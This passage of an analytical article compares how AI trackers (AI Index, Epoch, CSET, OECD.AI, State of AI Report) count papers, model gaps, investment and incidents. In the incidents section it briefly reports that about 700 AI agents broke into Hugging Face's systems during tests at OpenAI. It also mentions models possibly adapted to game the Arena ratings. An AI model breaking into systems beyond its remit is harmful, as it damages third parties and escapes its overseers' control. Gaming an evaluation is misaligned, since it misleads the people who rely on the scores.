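If Epoch's staff miss a model, it is absent from both Epoch's database and the AI Index's chart, and the two totals still agree. A journalist who checks the AI Index's count against Epoch's can catch a copying error or an outdated snapshot of the data, but not a mistake in Epoch's list.

Partial overlap in data is harder to notice. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an outside study, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance was falling five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. Its own analysis gives some support to the 13-fold fall that Benaich takes from Epoch, but it used data from Epoch and Artificial Analysis, so mistakes in Epoch's records could affect both results.

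Separate databases can also have the same gaps. In 2024, Epoch's list and Stanford's Ecosystem Graphs seemed to confirm each other's data on South Korea, but both probably missed models that had received little coverage in English.

The 2026 AI Index includes a better example of one estimate confirming another. Epoch estimates that the rated power of AI chips was 5.4 gigawatts at the end of 2024, and another researcher, de Vries-Gao, estimates about 5.2 gigawatts. The two may share some company data, but their close agreement is still evidence that the figure is about right. Their estimates differ much more once they include cooling and other equipment, at 13.5 gigawatts from Epoch and 9.4 from de Vries-Gao, because Epoch multiplies the chips' power by 2.5 while de Vries-Gao's figures imply a factor of about 1.8. The power of the chips is therefore much better established than the total for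 data centres.

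## Why the trackers answer the same question differently

Trackers that share sources can still publish very different figures. Depending on the tracker, China's share of the world's AI papers is 18% or 25%, and AI companies in the United States raised 23 or 14 times as much private money as those in China in 2025. Different definitions explain most of these gaps, and different dates explain some. In a few cases, the trackers nearly agree on the numbers but interpret them differently.

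### China's share of AI papers

For 2024, Stanford HAI gives China 17.8% of AI papers and the United States 7.3%, with 39.3% of unknown origin. Leaving out the unknowns raises China's share considerably:

17.8 ÷ (100 − 39.3) = 17.8 ÷ 60.7 ≈ 29%

This assumes that the papers without an address come from the same mix of countries as the others. The share would stay at 17.8% if none of them were Chinese and rise to 57% if all of them were. The true figure is probably nearer to 29% than to either extreme, but it can't be determined from the data. In the same chapter, Stanford HAI leaves the unknowns out of its chart of papers by sector, so readers can't assume that all its percentages are calculated the same way.

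Missing addresses also distort trends. The American share fell by three percentage points in 2024, when the unknown category jumped. Much of that fall may come from American papers with missing addresses.

CSET's figures are higher than the AI Index's. ETO puts China's share of English-language AI articles at 25% for 2019–2024 and the American share at 14%. ETO counts AI papers in every field, while the AI Index's figure covers only computer science. The two also seem to divide by different totals. ETO's figure is a share of papers, so a joint Chinese-American paper counts fully for both countries, and the shares can add up to more than 100%. The AI Index's shares add up to 100%, which suggests that Stanford HAI divides by the total number of country credits. This would make each country's share a little smaller.

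Comparing the two countries with each other is more useful, because their ratio doesn't depend on the total. In the AI Index, China has 2.4 times as many papers as the United States. In ETO's data, it has 1.8 times as many (459,932 against 261,681). ETO's figures cover six years, however, during which China's output grew by 119% and America's by 35%. If both grew steadily, ETO's figures imply a ratio of about 2.1 or 2.2 for 2024. The trackers therefore nearly agree that China now publishes a little more than twice as many AI papers as the United States.

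The AI Index and CSET probably both miss a lot of Chinese work. The AI Index covers only English-language papers. CSET's classifier can include a paper written in Chinese, but only if it has an English title or abstract. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory also warns that its collection lacks many journals based in China, because it and many other foreign organisations have lost access to them.

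Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes CSET's current data as limited to articles with an English title or abstract. Our World in Data described the previous release, from October 2025, as covering English- and Chinese-language articles. For anyone who reuses the data, this change alone could produce a drop in China's numbers between the two releases.

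OECD.AI uses the same catalogue as the AI Index, but its methodological note, *OpenAlex*, mentions no language requirement. A paper counts as AI only if the catalogue tags it as "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", so a computer vision paper with neither tag is left out. The authors' institutions are known for only about 51% of the papers counted.

OECD.AI also offers a fractional count, which divides credit for each paper among its authors. A paper with two American authors and one Chinese author adds two-thirds to the American count and one-third to the Chinese count, instead of one to each. Countries whose researchers often work with foreigners do worse on the fractional count.

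| | AI Index | CSET | OECD.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's share | 17.8% (2024) | 25% (2019–2024) | Depends on the chart settings |
| Papers covered | AI within computer science | AI in any field | Papers with an AI or machine learning tag |
| Language | English only | English title or abstract | No stated rule |
| Joint papers | One credit per country | One credit per country | Whole or fractional |

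The definition of an AI paper can matter even more. Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* cites a white paper that counts 273,900 AI publications from China in 2024. That is more than the AI Index's total of about 258,000 for the whole world. The white paper, from two Shanghai institutions and a unit of the publisher Springer Nature, is about AI in scientific research, so it probably includes many papers from outside computer science.

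### How far Chinese models trail

Stanford's 2026 AI Index says the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". Its main evidence comes from Arena, a website that rates models by showing users answers from two unnamed models and asking which is better. In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The Index gives the difference as 39 points, or 2.7%.

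The percentage means little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, its predictions would stay the same but the gap would shrink to 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000, the gap would grow to 8.4%. Only the difference in points has a meaning, which a standard formula converts into the share of users who should prefer the leader:

share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

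For 39 points this is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.80), or about 56%. Leaving ties aside, users would choose the American model's answer 56 times in 100 and the Chinese model's 44 times. The same formula makes other gaps in the AI Index easier to compare:

| Leader and follower | Date | Gap in points | Gap in the AI Index | Users preferring the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best closed and open-weight models | May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
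| Best US and Chinese models | February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| Best US and Chinese models | March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Best closed and open-weight models | March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |

Stanford HAI says the 49-point gap between closed and open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) has "reopened", and the 39-point gap between the countries has closed. Both gaps could fairly be called small. They differ by only one or two users in 100, and the gap between the countries was also wider than a year earlier.

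Arena is also an imperfect measure of ability because it records which answers people prefer, and a model that more users prefer may still be worse at hard problems. Stanford HAI cites Singh and colleagues, who argue that companies can test several versions of a model on the platform and that a high rating may partly reflect adaptation to it.

Epoch AI measures the gap between American and Chinese models in months. It combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares when each country's models reached the same level. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Because the average covers about three years and the newest model in the data dates from December 2025, it is weak evidence about the gap today.

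Epoch AI later found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The analysis did not compare countries, but the top open-weight model on Arena in March, GLM-5, was Chinese. If Chinese companies also made the leading open-weight models in Epoch's data, China's average lag this year was probably no more than about four months.

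In October, Benaich described the frontier as "a three-lab race" between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American. That tells us who is in front, but not by how much. The list also depends on the date and the measure. In March, Elon Musk's xAI was second on Arena, ahead of Google and OpenAI.

New models can quickly make any of these answers out of date. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that revived the debate. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A company can choose benchmarks that suit its model, but Claude Fable 5, the strongest American model, still did at least as well as Kimi K3 on the other 23.

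The trackers' answers are compatible because users can choose a Chinese model's answer almost half the time even though Chinese developers still need several months to match American results on harder tests.

### Private investment

The AI Index takes its investment figures from Quid. The OECD takes its figures from Preqin, which tracks private financial markets, and analyses them in OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. Both cover 2025, but they differ widely:

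| Money raised by AI companies in 2025 (US$ billion) | AI Index (Quid) | OECD.AI (Preqin) |
|---|---|---|
| World | 344.7 | 258.7 |
| United States | 285.9 | 194 |
| China | 12.4 | 13.9 |
| United Kingdom | 5.9 | 13.8 |
| Generative AI companies, worldwide | 170.9 | 35.3 |

Scope explains part of the difference. Stanford HAI includes venture capital and other private financing, such as private equity, while the OECD counts only venture capital. According to its methodological note, *Preqin data*, the OECD also excludes mergers and sales of existing shares between investors, because that money does not help a start-up grow.

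The OECD's figures are higher than Quid's for China and more than twice as high for the United Kingdom, although the OECD's narrower scope should make them lower. The OECD reports that three large deals brought British AI companies $6.7 billion, which is more than Quid's total for the country. Quid must have left out at least one of these deals, recorded a smaller amount for it, or assigned it to another country or year.

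The trackers also define AI companies differently. The AI Index covers AI and machine-learning companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The OECD uses Preqin's industry labels and searches company descriptions for keywords such as "neural network" and "autonomous vehicles". For generative AI, the keywords include "text generation" and "chat gpt".

This method probably misses important generative AI companies, so the OECD's generative AI figure is probably much too low. Stanford HAI lists a single $40 billion funding round for OpenAI in March 2025, which is more than the OECD's total for all generative AI companies that year. Preqin also places model developers such as Anthropic, Mistral and xAI under "IT infrastructure and hosting". The OECD may count them as AI companies but not as generative AI companies if their descriptions lack the right words.

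The choice of companies matters even more for older years. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, charts OECD.AI data showing venture capital of $598 billion for the United States and $276 billion for China between 2012 and 2024. Quid's totals for 2013–2024 are about $471 billion and $119 billion. The American total is thus 2.2 times the Chinese total in OECD.AI's data and 3.9 times in Quid's. Self-driving cars may be one reason for the difference. The OECD reports that companies in transport and autonomous vehicles raised $147.4 billion between 2012 and 2022, 94% of it in the United States and China, and Quid may not class all of them as AI companies.

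Whether 2025 was exceptional depends on the source. In Quid's data, private investment was more than twice as high as in 2021, the peak of the previous boom. In Preqin's data, venture capital was about the same in both years, at $257.3 billion in 2021 and $258.7 billion in 2025. Preqin often adds small deals later, so its 2025 figure may rise, but small deals are unlikely to close so large a gap.

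Neither Quid's figures nor the OECD's fully cover Chinese state support. Stanford HAI warns that Quid's figures omit government guidance funds, which Chinese authorities set up to earn returns and pursue state priorities. These funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Adding all of it to Quid's total for China since 2013 would cut the American lead from 5.7 times to about 2.4 times. This estimate is rough because the periods differ and some of the money may already be in Quid's data. The OECD also excludes governments' own investments, although a state-backed investor in a venture capital deal could still appear in its figures.

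Company spending is another large omission. CSET's tracker uses Crunchbase data and, as ETO points out, leaves out all investment in publicly traded companies. Benaich puts planned capital spending by four large American cloud companies at about $733 billion for 2026. Not all of that is for AI, but it is more than twice Quid's worldwide total for private investment in 2025. A headline about "AI investment" could refer to any of these amounts, or to the AI Index's broadest figure of $581.7 billion, which includes mergers and public share offerings.

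### AI incidents

The 2026 AI Index counts 362 AI incidents in 2025, a number that Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) repeats. The previous edition counted 233 for 2024. The Index takes its counts from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm or near-harm involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review the submissions and group those about the same event.

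The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor instead uses software to find news articles that describe harm from AI and to group articles about the same event. It also looks for "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm. The monitor covers more kinds of events and can process far more articles than volunteers can read, but it is more likely to misclassify a story or count one event twice. Its totals are therefore not comparable with the AI Index's.

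Even a careful editor must decide what counts as one incident. During tests at OpenAI in 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, according to an investigation that Benaich cites. An editor could reasonably record the attack as a single incident, and it would then add as much to the total as a chatbot's harmful answer to one user.

Recorded incidents rose 55%, from 233 to 362, but AI did not necessarily become 55% more dangerous. Journalists may have covered AI more closely, people may have submitted more reports, and more people used AI. If the number of users doubled over the same year, incidents per user would have fallen by about 22%. Both sources depend heavily on press coverage, so they probably miss harms that victims never notice or that companies keep private.

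### Different stories from similar evidence

The 2026 AI Index and the State of AI Report often start from the same developments. Both report, in similar words, that models have taken only months to master benchmarks meant to last for years. Stanford HAI treats this as a measurement problem. It discusses leaked test questions and poor documentation, and cites a review that found 42% of the questions in one widely used mathematics benchmark invalid. Benaich also asks for better tests, but moves on to what the models can now do and expects many of their remaining weaknesses to disappear.

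The contrast is sharper for robots. The AI Index reports that they succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Benaich, who is more optimistic about robotics, cites a robot from the company Skild that scored 66% on unfamiliar tasks, against 9% for a comparison model. The two figures may both be right, since the AI Index is describing current performance and Benaich is describing improvement. But Skild devised the measure itself and gave credit for individual steps, so a score of 66% does not mean that the robot completed two-thirds of its tasks.

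They also give different explanations for why AI use varies. Benaich attributes much of the gap between people who benefit from AI and those who do not to a "human skill issue". Stanford HAI compares countries and finds that adoption rises strongly with income per person, although the United States ranks only 24th, at 28.3%. Skill could explain differences between two office workers with the same tools, but it explains differences between rich and poor countries less convincingly.

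These choices follow from what each report is meant to show. A recurring theme of the AI Index is that AI is advancing faster than the institutions that test, regulate and adopt it, so much of the report covers weak benchmarks, unequal investment and effects on jobs. For example, the AI Index reports that employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024. Officials can use such figures to see where policy may be falling behind. The emphasis on gaps can make progress look more troubled than a list of the same results would.

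Benaich is more interested in which companies are winning and what will happen next. The introduction to the 2026 report puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion by late summer, up from about $30 billion at the start of the year. One of the report's nine forecasts is that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power. Readers get newer evidence than the AI Index offered in April, along with opinions that later events can prove wrong. They are likely to find less about the people and countries that AI companies do not serve.
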